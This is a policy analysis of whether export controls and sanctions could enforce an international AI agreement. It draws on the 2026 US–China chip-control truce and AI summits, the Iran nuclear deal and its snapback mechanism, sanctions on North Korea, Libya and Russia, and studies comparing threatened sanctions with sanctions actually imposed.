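Under Chinese pressure, the United States gave up a rule that was six weeks old, but it kept the main controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. The truce suggests that retaliation can stop a new control more easily than an established one. Governments that expected to need controls for an AI agreement would have a reason to introduce them early, although doing so could provoke the same retaliation.

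### What happened when the suspensions ran out

Both governments extended the truce for two months. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), filed on 5 November, moved the end of the US suspension to 10 January 2027. China announced on 9 November that it would suspend the October rare-earth controls until the same date. It also extended the suspension of its measures against the 16 organisations. Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) attributes that extension to an agreement in the latest round of trade talks. According to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of unreliable entity list measures on certain U.S. firms* (2026), the 11 companies on the unreliable entity list got the same extension.

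On 24 November China extended the suspension of its gallium ban, as Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) reports. The truce never covered all of China's controls, however:

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| US affiliates rule | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
| China's rare-earth controls of October 2025 | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
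| China's measures against 16 and 11 US organisations | Suspended until about 10 January 2027 |
| China's ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports to the US | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
| China's licence requirement for seven rare earths (April 2025) | In force |
| China's ban on dual-use exports to US military users | In force |
| US controls on advanced chips | In force, and tighter since November 2026 |

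China can slow magnet shipments without breaking the truce. *China weighs response to new US AI chip curbs* (Stan, 2026) reports that US officials complain magnets are arriving too slowly.

The measures suspended under the US–China truce return automatically if nobody extends the suspensions. In an AI agreement, a penalty that returned automatically might deter cheating better than one that members had to agree on again, but the members would need to tie it to a violation. The truce's measures return on a set date, whatever either side has done, and companies can plan only two months ahead.

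### China's reaction to the November 2026 rule

According to Stan, the truce also rests on an unwritten bargain in which the United States avoids new technology controls and China keeps exporting minerals. The BIS rule of 16 November, which restricted Chinese companies' use of chips in foreign data centres, strained that bargain.

Under the rule, China could lose a lot of computing power. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that by the end of 2027 China would get nearly a third of its advanced computing power by renting it overseas and another 7 per cent through smuggling. If that forecast was right, the United States was now trying to cut off the sources of almost two-fifths of that power, though how much China loses depends on enforcement.

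The next day, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called the rule "typical economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Long-arm jurisdiction means applying one country's law to conduct in another, which China's own October 2025 controls would also have done.

China's commerce ministry accused the United States of abusing export controls and departing from what the two presidents had agreed. It said China would take countermeasures if the United States persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Stanciuc's *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs* (2026) reports that the ministry also called for talks.

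China could have retaliated by letting the gallium suspension expire on 27 November, but it extended the suspension three days before that date. By early December it had announced no countermeasure to the rule. On 1 December, in response to a US advisory on the risks of doing business in China, the commerce ministry again complained about US export controls but made no new threats, according to Xinhua's *Chinese commerce ministry firmly opposes U.S. business advisory on China* (2026).

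China had retaliated earlier in the year despite the truce. In August 2026 it tightened controls on drone exports to the United States, banned dealings with six US organisations and began a security review of imported printers and copiers. According to China Daily's *Measures unveiled to counter US curbs* (2026), China was responding to US restrictions on Chinese telecoms equipment, drones and other products. The commerce ministry called its measures "overall restrained".

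Chinese experts offer some reasons for China's restraint in November. Zhou Mi, a researcher at the commerce ministry, said that China was being patient while the United States worked out what it wanted, and that it still had "many options", according to The Straits Times. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University said that China was keeping the chip dispute separate from the truce but could escalate if the next US control went further. Xi also has reason to want calm before a Communist Party leadership congress in 2027.

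Trump had also pressed Nvidia to bring back Jensen Huang, a leading opponent of chip controls, who had resigned as chief executive earlier in November. Dennis Wilder, a former CIA official, called Huang's return a "huge victory" for China because it showed that Trump believed in technology exports. There is no evidence that Huang's return caused the extension.

It is too early to conclude that China has accepted the rule. The 90-day grace period for data centres with existing Chinese customers lasts until about mid-February 2027. All the suspensions in the table end before then, so China will have to decide whether to renew them without yet knowing how much computing power it has lost.

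### What the 2026 summits agreed

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November 2026. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports that AI was on the agenda of the trade talks before the September summit. In those talks, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent pressed for a channel to handle AI incidents, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). His department later helped write the November chip rule, so he was working on cooperation and restrictions at the same time.

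The September summit produced the incident channel and a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that the two sides also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, but that the summit produced "no major breakthroughs". Berkowitz points out that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each government would have to tell the other.

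The White House said that the US and Chinese governments had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese text quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) calls it "AI". The difference may be only branding, but a treaty banning artificial superintelligence would need a definition that both governments accepted. According to BigGo Finance, Trump and Xi discussed superintelligence in Shenzhen without going into a definition.

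The Shenzhen meeting took place on 19 November, three days after BIS announced the chip rule. According to AsiaOne, Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in AI's military decisions and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". This is broader than the November 2024 statement in which Xi and President Biden agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. But the reported terms include no way to check compliance, and a government could let software choose nearly everything while an officer gave the final approval.

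The leaders also agreed to continue the trade truce and draw up an "action plan" for relations between the two countries, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that they did not settle their disputes over AI chips and export controls. They also did not finish the tariff deal, which they left for a G20 meeting in Miami in mid-December.

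### Do controls help to get an agreement?

Chip controls could give the United States something to offer in return for limits on AI. If China expects to stay behind, it would give up less in a mutual halt than the United States would. The United States could then promise to relax the controls once China had accepted inspections. Licences are a convenient way to do this because officials can grant them in stages and stop if China breaks its promises.

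The events of 2025 show that the United States and China will both trade export controls, even ones they have justified on national security grounds. But the United States has used access to chips to get things other than limits on AI. It linked sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China's exports of magnets, and asked Nvidia for a share of its H20 revenue from China. It then allowed H200 sales with a 25 per cent tariff, according to Chatham House. Neither government has publicly offered to exchange chips for limits on AI, so nobody knows whether China would accept such a deal.

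China's weak demand for the H200 suggests that China wouldn't give up much for that chip. Blackwell chips, chipmaking equipment and rented computing power would probably be worth more to it. But if the Blackwell ban in the annual defence bill became law, Trump could not offer those chips without going back to Congress. A ban in law makes it harder for a president to trade controls away for magnets, but also for an AI agreement.

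The controls may also lose value as a bargaining tool over time. Chatham House argues that better algorithms, smuggling and more efficient models are reducing the importance of the best chips. If so, the United States would do better to negotiate soon. China's leverage from minerals is also declining, but slowly enough to remain considerable for years. After China held back rare earths from Japan in 2010, Japan invested in an Australian supplier and cut China's share of its rare-earth imports from about 90 per cent to about 60 per cent over the next decade.

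Relaxing chip controls, unlike relaxing tariffs, also gives China more of the capability that the agreement is supposed to limit. The United States could lessen this problem by offering computing power in monitored data centres abroad, where the operator could cut off China's access if China broke the agreement.

Critics worry that the controls destroy the trust an agreement needs. BIS justified its 2026 rule on the H200 partly by citing the benefits of US leadership in AI, and Bessent said after Shenzhen that American laboratories had to keep their lead. A Chinese official could reasonably suspect that a proposed limit on AI is another way to keep China behind. This suspicion would matter most for inspections, because China would have to show its data centres to the same foreigners who were trying to restrict its chip supply.

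There is some evidence for this worry. When the US and China held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, the Chinese side used them partly to complain about US technology restrictions. Two months later China suspended talks on nuclear arms control because of US arms sales to Taiwan, which shows that it will sometimes stop safety talks over another dispute. But in November 2026 China went ahead with the Shenzhen meeting and agreed to the military pledge despite the new chip rule. The two countries also distrusted each other long before the chip controls, and lifting the controls would not end that distrust.

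The controls have therefore not prevented modest agreements on AI, but there is no sign that they produced those agreements. Both sides give up little by setting up an incident channel or making a promise about military decisions. Members of an agreement to stop training more powerful models would give up far more, and would need much more confidence in each other.

The history of the controls would also affect how China saw later penalties. Suppose the United States and China joined an AI agreement, and the United States then cut off chip sales because it believed China had cheated. China could describe the cutoff as the same policy it had faced since 2022. Other members might find that plausible, especially if American companies gained from it.

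The members could make the accusation harder to sustain by letting an international body decide whether a violation had happened and by stating in advance what China would have to do to get the sales restored. The United States could also start the agreement by dropping the controls it used mainly for competition, so that any new restriction would clearly be a response to a violation.

The same rules would have to apply to the United States. A ban on chip sales would be a weak penalty for the United States, which designs the chips, but a ban on Chinese rare earths would hurt it. China's minerals make China harder to punish, but they could also make an agreement between equals more credible, because each country could withhold something important if the other cheated.

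## Have sanctions stopped determined states?

Most governments under sanctions have less power to retaliate than China does. Iran, North Korea and Libya all pursued nuclear weapons technology while under sanctions. Only Libya gave up its programme, and officials who took part in the negotiations disagree about why. Russia has faced a broad ban on imported chips since it invaded Ukraine in February 2022.

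Sanctions and export controls that do not stop a programme can still delay it, make it more expensive, or lead to a negotiated limit, in which the target keeps part of the programme and accepts a cap on it. The table shows what they achieved in each case.

| Target | Delay | Higher cost | Negotiated limit | Abandonment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran | Little before 2015, then substantial under the deal | Very high | Yes, from 2015 until Iran began exceeding it in 2019 | No |
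| North Korea | Unclear | Very high from 2017 | A partial shutdown in 2007 and 2008 | No |
| Libya | Probably some | Moderate | No | Yes, in 2003, for disputed reasons |
| Russia | About six months for missiles | Moderate | No | No |

### Iran before the 2015 deal

In July 2006 the UN Security Council demanded that Iran suspend *enrichment*, the process of raising the share of uranium-235 in uranium. Power-station fuel usually contains less than 5 per cent uranium-235 and weapons about 90 per cent, but the same machines, called centrifuges, can make both. Iran refused, so that December the Council banned sales of nuclear and missile technology to it. By 2010 the Council had added restrictions on arms, finance and shipping. The number of centrifuges in Iran still grew, from a few hundred in 2006 to about 19,000 in 2013.

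The sanctions of 2010 to 2012 hurt Iran more because they reached its customers. A US law of 2010 threatened to cut foreign banks off from the American financial system if they dealt with blacklisted Iranian banks. Another, at the end of 2011, extended the threat to banks that handled payments for Iranian oil. A country could protect its banks for 180 days at a time by significantly cutting its purchases of Iranian oil. The European Union stopped buying Iranian oil in July 2012.

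Iran's oil exports fell from about 2.5 million barrels a day in 2011 to 1.1 million by mid-2013. In the *Testimony of Treasury Secretary Jacob J. Lew* (July 2015), Lew said Iran had lost more than $160 billion in oil revenue since 2012 and that its economy was about 20 per cent smaller than it would have been on its earlier growth path. He was defending his own department's policy, and he attributed the whole 20 per cent shortfall to sanctions, although oil prices had also collapsed in 2014.

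Lew said Iran would not have negotiated without the sanctions. *Iran Sanctions* (Katzman, 2022), a report for the US Congress, says more cautiously that many experts believe the sanctions contributed. The timing supports this view. Iranians elected Hassan Rouhani president in June 2013 on a promise to revive the economy, and his government reached an interim deal that November.

But the United States and its partners had also changed their demand, from suspending enrichment to limiting it. And Iran was not desperate. Six months before the final deal, Clawson (2015) testified to the US Senate that Iran's new budget assumed only slightly higher oil exports than the year before, and concluded that Iran's leaders had learned to live with the existing sanctions. The deal probably needed both the pressure and the concession.

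Lew also argued that other countries would have stopped enforcing the sanctions if the United States had rejected a deal they considered good. If he was right, a coalition can only demand terms that every important member is willing to keep enforcing sanctions to get.

### Breakout time

Iran signed the deal, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, with the five permanent members of the Security Council, Germany and the European Union. Iran could enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent and keep no more than 300 kilograms of it in the gas form that centrifuges use. It also had to give up about two-thirds of its centrifuges.

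The negotiators chose these limits to lengthen Iran's breakout time, which in this case means the time it would need to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. Most of these US estimates come from the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026):

| Date | Iran's estimated breakout time |
|---|---|
| October 2013 | 2 to 3 months |
| Under the deal | At least 12 months |
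| March 2022 | As little as 1 week |
| May 2025 | Probably less than 1 week |
| After the strikes of June 2025 | Unclear |

Jon Wolfsthal, a former White House official, explained that a year was meant to give other governments enough time to respond. Iran would also have had to build the bomb itself. US intelligence thought that would take about a year, though Iran could have done some of this while enriching uranium.

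The estimate assumed that Iran would use its declared plants, where inspectors could watch. The US government long thought Iran was more likely to use secret ones. Breakout time can also be hard to restore. By 2021 Iran had learned to run better centrifuges, and US officials said returning to the deal's limits would no longer bring breakout time back to a full year. Engineers who broke an AI agreement would likewise keep what they had learned, even if their government later gave up the chips.

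### How snapback escapes a veto

The Security Council needed a way to restore its sanctions if Iran cheated. An ordinary resolution to restore them would have been open to a veto by Russia or China. The solution was *snapback*, a procedure that restores suspended sanctions unless a vote is passed to keep them suspended. The text is in the United Nations' *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement* (2015), and Security Council Report's *Iran* (2025) explains how it fits with the deal's own procedure for disputes:

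1. A participant that accuses another of "significant non-performance" takes the complaint to a joint commission, which has up to 35 days to settle it.
2. If that fails, the participant can notify the Security Council, which starts a 30-day clock.
3. The Council must vote on a resolution to *keep* the sanctions lifted. If no member proposes one within 10 days, the Council's president has to.
4. The resolution needs nine of the 15 votes and no veto. If it fails, the old sanctions return automatically at the end of the 30 days.

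A veto can only stop the Council from acting, and under snapback the sanctions return if the Council does not act. The United States, Britain or France could therefore restore them alone, even if the other 14 members objected.

Russia and China accepted snapback partly because it was temporary. It would expire in October 2025, ten years after the deal took effect. Iran put on record that it would treat snapback as a reason to stop complying, so using the penalty was likely to end the deal it was supposed to protect.

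The full procedure can take 65 days. That was short compared with the year Iran would have needed to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for a bomb, but 2,000 H100s could finish a training run the size of DeepSeek-R1's in about seven weeks.

### The US exit

President Trump left the deal in May 2018 and restored all US sanctions, although inspectors had found that Iran was complying with the deal's limits. He wanted a broader agreement that would also cover issues such as Iran's missiles and the armed groups it supports abroad. The economic damage was again severe. Iran's economy shrank by about 6 per cent in 2018 and nearly 7 per cent in 2019, according to International Monetary Fund figures cited in Middle East Eye's *How US sanctions, external threats destroyed Iran's economy*.

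This time Iran expanded its programme. It waited about a year while European governments tried to keep some trade going, then began to exceed the deal's limits in mid-2019. It later enriched uranium to 60 per cent, which is most of the way to weapons grade.

Iran accepted nuclear limits after 2013, when doing so could bring sanctions relief, and broke them in 2019, after losing that relief in 2018 even though it was complying. The availability of relief is a more likely explanation for the change than the size of Iran's economic losses, which were severe both times.

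The US exit also weakened snapback. When the Trump administration tried to use it in August 2020, most of the Council refused to recognise the attempt because the United States was no longer a participant.

### The return of UN sanctions

Britain, France and Germany triggered snapback on 28 August 2025, saying that Iran's stock of enriched uranium was more than 40 times the agreed limit. South Korea, as Council president, put forward the required resolution to keep the sanctions lifted. It got four votes in favour and nine against, so it failed without a veto. Russia and China had already drafted a resolution for a six-month delay, which the Council rejected a week later by the same margin, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2025). The sanctions returned at the end of September, three weeks before snapback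 would have expired.

Russia's representative told the UN Security Council, "There has been no snapback and there will be no snapback." According to Security Council Report's *June 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026), Russia, China and Iran hold that the Council's role ended in October 2025, when the 2015 resolution was due to expire, while Britain, France and Germany hold that all the earlier sanctions are in force.

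The dispute has severely weakened enforcement. A year after the sanctions returned, the UN committee that oversees them had no chair and no panel of experts to investigate violations, according to The National's *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee* (2026). The National's *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight-month deadlock* (2026) reports that the dispute also delayed the choice of leaders for the Council's other committees. Snapback can stop Russia from blocking sanctions in the Council but can't make it apply them. VOA reports that the United States accuses Russia of giving Iran attack helicopters in January 2026, a transfer the restored sanctions forbid.

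The process for declaring a violation was also slow. In June 2025 the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, found Iran in breach of its obligations over questions that had been open for more than six years. The board twice put off reporting Iran to the Security Council, in June and September 2025, according to the UK government's *NPT safeguards agreement with Iran* (2026). It reported Iran in September 2026, by 23 votes to three. Murphy (2026), in *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*, thinks the Council is unlikely to act, because Russia and China can veto any new measure.

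### The wars of 2025 and 2026

Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites over 12 days in June 2025. They attacked again on 28 February 2026, starting a war that lasted until a ceasefire on 8 April. The 2025 strikes destroyed or badly damaged every known Iranian enrichment plant except possibly one at Isfahan, and inspectors don't know that plant's exact location or condition, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

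*Iran's Nuclear Enrichment Progress*, published by FDD, a Washington institute that opposed the 2015 nuclear deal, argues that the strikes set Iran back more than diplomacy ever did, "at least temporarily". This has some support, since in spring 2026 both the US director of national intelligence and Iran's ambassador to the IAEA said that Iran was not enriching uranium, whereas it had continued to enrich under the deal.

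But other governments now know much less about the programme. Iran has not let inspectors return to the bombed sites. Before the attacks, Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent, enough for about 10 weapons if enriched further. The IAEA believes more than 200 kilograms of this uranium remain at one site, but its inspectors can't check.

Sanctions relief was again part of the bargaining after the second war. A memorandum of June 2026 called for Iran at least to dilute its enriched uranium, while the United States would waive sanctions without ending them permanently (AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026)). The two sides missed their 17 August deadline for agreeing on the details (Xinhua's *Tehran never leaves negotiating table, ready to engage in talks* (2026)). In November Trump said the United States didn't need a deal (the Arms Control Association's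 *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026)). Iran's security chief insists the uranium will not leave the country (RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*). After 20 years of sanctions, Iran has not given up its programme, and there is no public evidence that it has built a bomb.

### North Korea

North Korea was poorer and more isolated than Iran, yet it tested six nuclear devices between 2006 and 2017. The Security Council demanded that the country abandon its nuclear weapons completely, verifiably and irreversibly, and tightened sanctions after each test.

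The early resolutions mostly covered weapons, related technology and luxury goods. The Council did not target the whole economy until 2016 and 2017, after at least four nuclear tests. It then banned North Korea's exports of coal, iron, seafood and textiles, limited its imports of refined oil to 500,000 barrels a year and ordered other countries to send North Korean workers home. North Korea's exports fell by more than 90 per cent, from about $2.8 billion in 2016 to $0.24 billion in 2018, but by then it already had nuclear weapons.

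Financial pressure contributed to one limited agreement with North Korea. In 2005 a US Treasury warning led a bank in Macau to freeze about $25 million of North Korean money. North Korea walked out of nuclear talks and tested its first device, then agreed in 2007 to shut its main reactor in exchange for fuel oil. It shut the reactor only after getting the money back. The agreement collapsed in a dispute over inspections, and in 2009 North Korea expelled the inspectors and tested again.

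The later sanctions also gave the United States something to trade. North Korea's leader, Kim Jong Un, evidently wanted relief from them, but not enough to disarm. At a summit in Hanoi in February 2019, he offered to dismantle his main nuclear complex if the Council lifted most of the sanctions it had imposed since 2016. Trump thought this was too little, since North Korea would have kept its weapons and its other nuclear sites.

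China could have put more pressure on North Korea, because it accounts for over 90 per cent of the country's recorded trade. It voted for every round of UN sanctions, and in 2017 and 2018 it enforced them fairly strictly. But China's government fears North Korea's collapse more than its nuclear weapons. After relations between Kim and China improved in 2018, enforcement weakened. UN experts repeatedly reported ships transferring coal and oil to one another at sea, and tankers delivering more fuel than the UN limit allowed.

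North Korea also raised money through cybertheft, which customs officers can't stop. The UN experts investigated 58 suspected cyberattacks carried out between 2017 and 2023, which they valued at about $3 billion. That is roughly $430 million a year, or about a sixth of the export income it had lost. In February 2025 its hackers stole another $1.5 billion from one cryptocurrency exchange, according to the US Federal Bureau of Investigation. North Korea has also sold Russia large quantities of shells and missiles since 2023, in breach of resolutions that Russia had voted for.

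In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN expert panel, which ended that April. The panel needed a new mandate every year, but the sanctions have no expiry date, so Russia couldn't end them in the same way. Eleven countries, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, set up a monitoring team to replace the panel, but it has no UN authority. If an AI agreement relied on the Security Council and its inspectors' mandate needed regular renewal, a veto could end inspections too.

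The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that North Korea had about 50 nuclear warheads by 2025. The sanctions may have slowed the programme by making parts and fuel harder to get, but nobody has shown by how much.

### Libya

In December 2003 Libya's leader, Muammar Gaddafi, announced that he would give up his nuclear and chemical weapons programmes, as states enforcing an AI ban would want a violator to do with its AI programme. American and British teams started removing nuclear equipment within weeks.

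Most of the sanctions on Libya were a response to terrorism. The United States imposed a nearly complete embargo in 1986 because of Libya's support for terrorism. UN sanctions followed in 1992, after Libya refused to hand over two suspects in the bombing of an airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland, which killed 270 people. The Security Council banned flights and arms sales, and later froze some assets and restricted oil equipment, but it never banned Libya's oil exports. Libya put its losses from the UN sanctions at about $33 billion, though it had a strong incentive to exaggerate.

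The sanctions achieved much of their purpose on terrorism. Libya surrendered the suspects in 1999, and the Council suspended the sanctions. In 2003 Libya accepted responsibility for the bombing and agreed to pay up to $2.7 billion in compensation, and the Council then lifted the sanctions permanently.

Sanctions did not stop Libya from buying nuclear technology. From the late 1990s it bought centrifuges and parts from the smuggling network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan, who also supplied a weapon design. Libya ordered enough parts for 10,000 centrifuges, but in 2003 it had no working enrichment plant, and some of the equipment was still in its original crates. The sanctions may have caused part of this delay, but Libya also had too few engineers who could assemble the machines.

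Members of the Bush administration credited the invasion of Iraq for Gaddafi's decision. Libyan officials approached British intelligence in March 2003, just as the war was about to start. In October, Western governments seized a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya, which made the programme hard to deny. Gaddafi made his announcement six days after US troops captured Saddam Hussein.

Martin Indyk, who had taken part in secret talks with Libya for the Clinton administration, disagreed. He wrote in 2004 that Libya had offered to give up its chemical weapons in 1999, long before the Iraq war, because it wanted the United States to lift its sanctions. Gaddafi needed American oil companies to modernise his ageing oil fields.

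Indyk's evidence is stronger for chemical weapons than for nuclear ones, since Libya's largest nuclear purchases came after the 1999 offer. But fear of invasion doesn't explain why Libya had been seeking a settlement for years. Sanctions probably gave Gaddafi the motive to make a deal, while the war and the captured ship made waiting riskier. The United States also made clear that it wanted his weapons rather than his removal, and it lifted most of its sanctions in 2004.

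In 2011 NATO aircraft supported an uprising against Gaddafi, and rebels killed him. North Korea's foreign ministry said Libya's disarmament deal had been a trick to leave the country defenceless. A government considering a similar bargain over AI could reasonably ask what would protect it after it gave up its chips.

### Russia

The sanctions on Russia are the best test of whether a large coalition can deny chips to a state at war. The United States, the European Union, Japan and other allies wanted to reduce Russia's ability to make weapons, whether or not its government changed its mind about Ukraine. They began restricting chip exports within days of the invasion, and the United States used the foreign direct product rule to cover chips made abroad. TSMC stopped making Russian-designed processors, and Russia's own factories could make only much older types.

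Investigators took apart captured missiles and drones to find out which parts mattered. The Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, found at least 450 kinds of foreign components in 27 Russian weapons and other military systems. The United States, the European Union, Japan and Britain used such evidence to draw up a common list of priority goods, which covered 50 customs categories by 2024. The top tier is four types of integrated circuit, including processors and memory chips, that Russia needs for precision weapons and can't make in sufficient quality. Customs officers and banks can check shipments against the list without expertise in weapons.

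The trade soon moved to Hong Kong, Turkey, the United Arab Emirates and Central Asia, where traders bought Western chips and resold them to Russia. By 2023 about 90 per cent of Russia's imported microelectronics came from China, according to US officials, though many of the chips carried Western brands. The Kyiv School of Economics and a group of sanctions experts estimated that Russia's imports of priority goods in the first ten months of 2023 were only about 10 per cent below their pre-war value. Since Russia was paying more for each item, the quantity had probably fallen further.

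The Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies measured the mark-up. Between 2021 and 2024 the prices of restricted goods that China sold to Russia rose by 87 per cent, while the prices of the same goods sold elsewhere rose by 9 per cent. Relative to other buyers, Russia therefore paid about:

1.87 ÷ 1.09 ≈ 1.72 times as much

A mark-up of 72 per cent adds little to the cost of a missile. If a $1 million missile contained $20,000 of foreign chips, the mark-up would add $14,400, or 1.4 per cent, to its cost. Chips make up a much larger share of the cost of an AI data centre, so the same mark-up would matter more there. But it would add only about $43 million to the price of the 2,000 H100s in the earlier example, which many governments could afford.

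Threatening banks worked better than targeting traders, at least for a while. In December 2023 the United States announced that foreign banks could lose access to its financial system if they handled payments for Russia's arms industry. Banks in China, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates began to refuse or delay Russian payments. China's monthly exports of priority goods to Russia fell from over $600 million that December to about $300 million in the following months. Some of the trade later resumed through smaller banks and intermediaries with little business in dollars.

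Western officials estimated that the controls slowed Russia's production of missiles and other weapons for at least six months in 2022. But in 2023 Russia was making more missiles than before the war. It had stockpiled some chips, taken others from civilian products and found new suppliers. Russia might have made even more missiles without the controls, so rising output doesn't prove that they had no effect. But the controls did not stop Russia from continuing the war, and by 2025 its factories were making thousands of attack drones a month.

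Russian weapons mostly use cheap chips that manufacturers make by the million for cars and household appliances. A smuggler can carry enough of them for many missiles in a suitcase. Advanced AI chips come from far fewer companies and are harder to replace. The head of Sberbank, Russia's largest bank and a leading AI developer, said in 2023 that graphics processors were the hardest hardware to replace.

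Russia has obtained advanced servers despite sanctions. In 2024 Bloomberg reported on trade records showing that an Indian pharmaceutical company had shipped 1,111 advanced Dell servers to Russia in five months, for about $300 million. Each server could hold eight AI chips, such as the H100, so the shipments could have contained almost 8,900 chips. If they were all H100s and ran as one cluster at half their top speed, Russia could use them to complete a training run the size of DeepSeek-R1's in about 11 days.

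## When does the threat of sanctions deter?

Iran, North Korea, Libya and Russia all went ahead with their plans despite the risk of sanctions. A government that dropped its plans for fear of sanctions would not be on that list, because nobody would have needed to impose any. Because of this *selection effect*, the cases where sanctions were imposed give a distorted picture of how often the threat deters.

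Members of an AI agreement would mainly want to deter other states, so they need to know how often threatening sanctions works, as well as how often imposing them does.

### The record of imposed sanctions

In *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues (2007) studied 174 sanctions episodes between 1914 and 2000. They scored each episode from 1 to 4 on how far the sanctioning government got what it wanted, and again from 1 to 4 on how much the sanctions contributed. They then multiplied the two scores and counted a product of 9 or more as a success.

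The 174 episodes produced 204 results because some had several targets or goals. Of these results, 70, or 34 per cent, were at least partly successful. Modest demands, such as the release of a political prisoner, succeeded about half the time. Attempts to weaken a country's military or force another major change of policy succeeded about 30 per cent of the time. CNAS's *Five Key Conditions Associated with Successful Sanctions Outcomes* (2019) puts the usual academic estimate at about 40 per cent for conventional trade and financial sanctions and 20 per cent for most narrower ones.

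Pape (1997), in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work*, thought the true figure was far lower. An earlier edition of the book had counted 40 successes in 115 episodes. Pape re-examined the 40 and accepted only five. He attributed 18 of the others to military force or a coup. The earlier edition had counted the Allied victory over Germany and Japan in the Second World War as a success for sanctions. Pape found no meaningful concession in eight more cases, classed six as trade disputes, and judged three unclear.

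Kimberly Ann Elliott, who co-wrote the book, disputed this recount, and Pape defended it in *Why Economic Sanctions Still Do Not Work*. They were partly answering different questions. Pape asked whether sanctions can replace force, while Elliott and her colleagues asked whether sanctions help, with or without force. Pape's question is closer to the one that matters for governments hoping to enforce an AI agreement without a war.

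Most of the five successes Pape counted were minor. For example, the Soviet Union released six British prisoners in 1933, and Canada dropped a plan to move its embassy in Israel to Jerusalem in 1979. But in two of the five, involving South Korea and El Salvador, the United States got its way by threatening sanctions, and never imposed them. So even Pape's count, the most sceptical, gives some support to the idea that threats work better than sanctions.

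The Global Sanctions Data Base, which a group of economists first published in 2020, covers more than 1,000 cases since 1950 but excludes threats that nobody carried out. In its data, the success rate of sanctions rose until the mid-1990s and then fell. Governments may have become worse at using sanctions or used them for harder goals. The rate would also fall if more of the targets willing to give in did so before sanctions began.

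### Counting the threats

Hufbauer and colleagues found only 11 cases that ended at the threat stage, and nine of those succeeded. They warn that these successes were probably easy victories over governments already inclined to give way.

Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi (2014), in *Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions 1945-2005*, searched news archives and reference works for threatened as well as imposed sanctions. They found 1,412 cases. In 567 of them (40 per cent), the threat was never carried out, so a dataset limited to imposed sanctions would miss them.

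*The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion* (Drezner, 2003) explains why threats of sanctions should succeed more often than imposed sanctions. Sanctions cost both sides money. A government that would rather concede than suffer sanctions, and believes the threat, does best to concede at once. Governments that hold out until sanctions begin are therefore more likely never to concede.

Threats over security are often secret, so Drezner tested this on 195 disputes in which US law required officials to make their threats openly. The disputes concerned trade barriers, workers' rights and environmental protection:

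| Subject | Cases with a threat only | Success rate | Cases with sanctions | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trade | 71 | 56% | 15 | 33% |
| Labour standards | 26 | 58% | 7 | 0% |
| Environment | 38 | 92% | 38 | 53% |
| All | 135 | 67% | 60 | 42% |

The United States got significant concessions in 115 of these disputes, 90 of them without imposing sanctions, so a study of sanctions alone would miss more than three-quarters of the successes. This gap between threats and sanctions is a more useful finding than the 67 per cent. That figure is a poor guide to how often threats would work over AI, because a government gives up much less by changing its fishing rules than by abandoning a weapons programme.

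Even these studies leave out standing threats, such as the US law that in effect threatens sanctions against any country that tests a nuclear device. Morgan and colleagues exclude them because most countries had no plans to test one, and counting them all as successes would be absurd. But some countries may have been tempted and held back, and those are the ones that matter most for judging a treaty.

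### Why friends concede more than rivals

*The Sanctions Paradox* (Drezner 1999) compares two cases from the early 1990s. After Iraq invaded Kuwait, UN sanctions cost it about half its national income, but it gave up no territory until a US-led coalition attacked. In 1991 the United States withheld guarantees for $10 billion in loans to Israel to stop it from building settlements in the occupied territories. Yitzhak Shamir's government refused and lost the next election. His successor, Yitzhak Rabin, agreed to freeze new settlements.

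Drezner argues that sanctions work less well against rivals because rivals expect to face each other again. A government that gives in to a rival loses something it may need in the next dispute and also shows that pressure works. A friendly government expects fewer such disputes, so it gives more weight to the immediate cost of the sanctions. The paradox is that governments are most eager to sanction their rivals, but those sanctions win the smallest concessions.

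The wider record is consistent with the idea that states concede less when they fear future disputes with the sender. Hufbauer and colleagues found that sanctions succeeded 46 per cent of the time when relations had been cordial and 19 per cent when they had been hostile. In seven of the nine successes against hostile states, the senders also used or threatened force. Fear of future disputes may not fully explain the gap, because friends usually have more trade and aid to lose.

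This is a problem for an agreement between the United States and China. Each would fear that a concession on AI could weaken it in later disputes, perhaps for decades.

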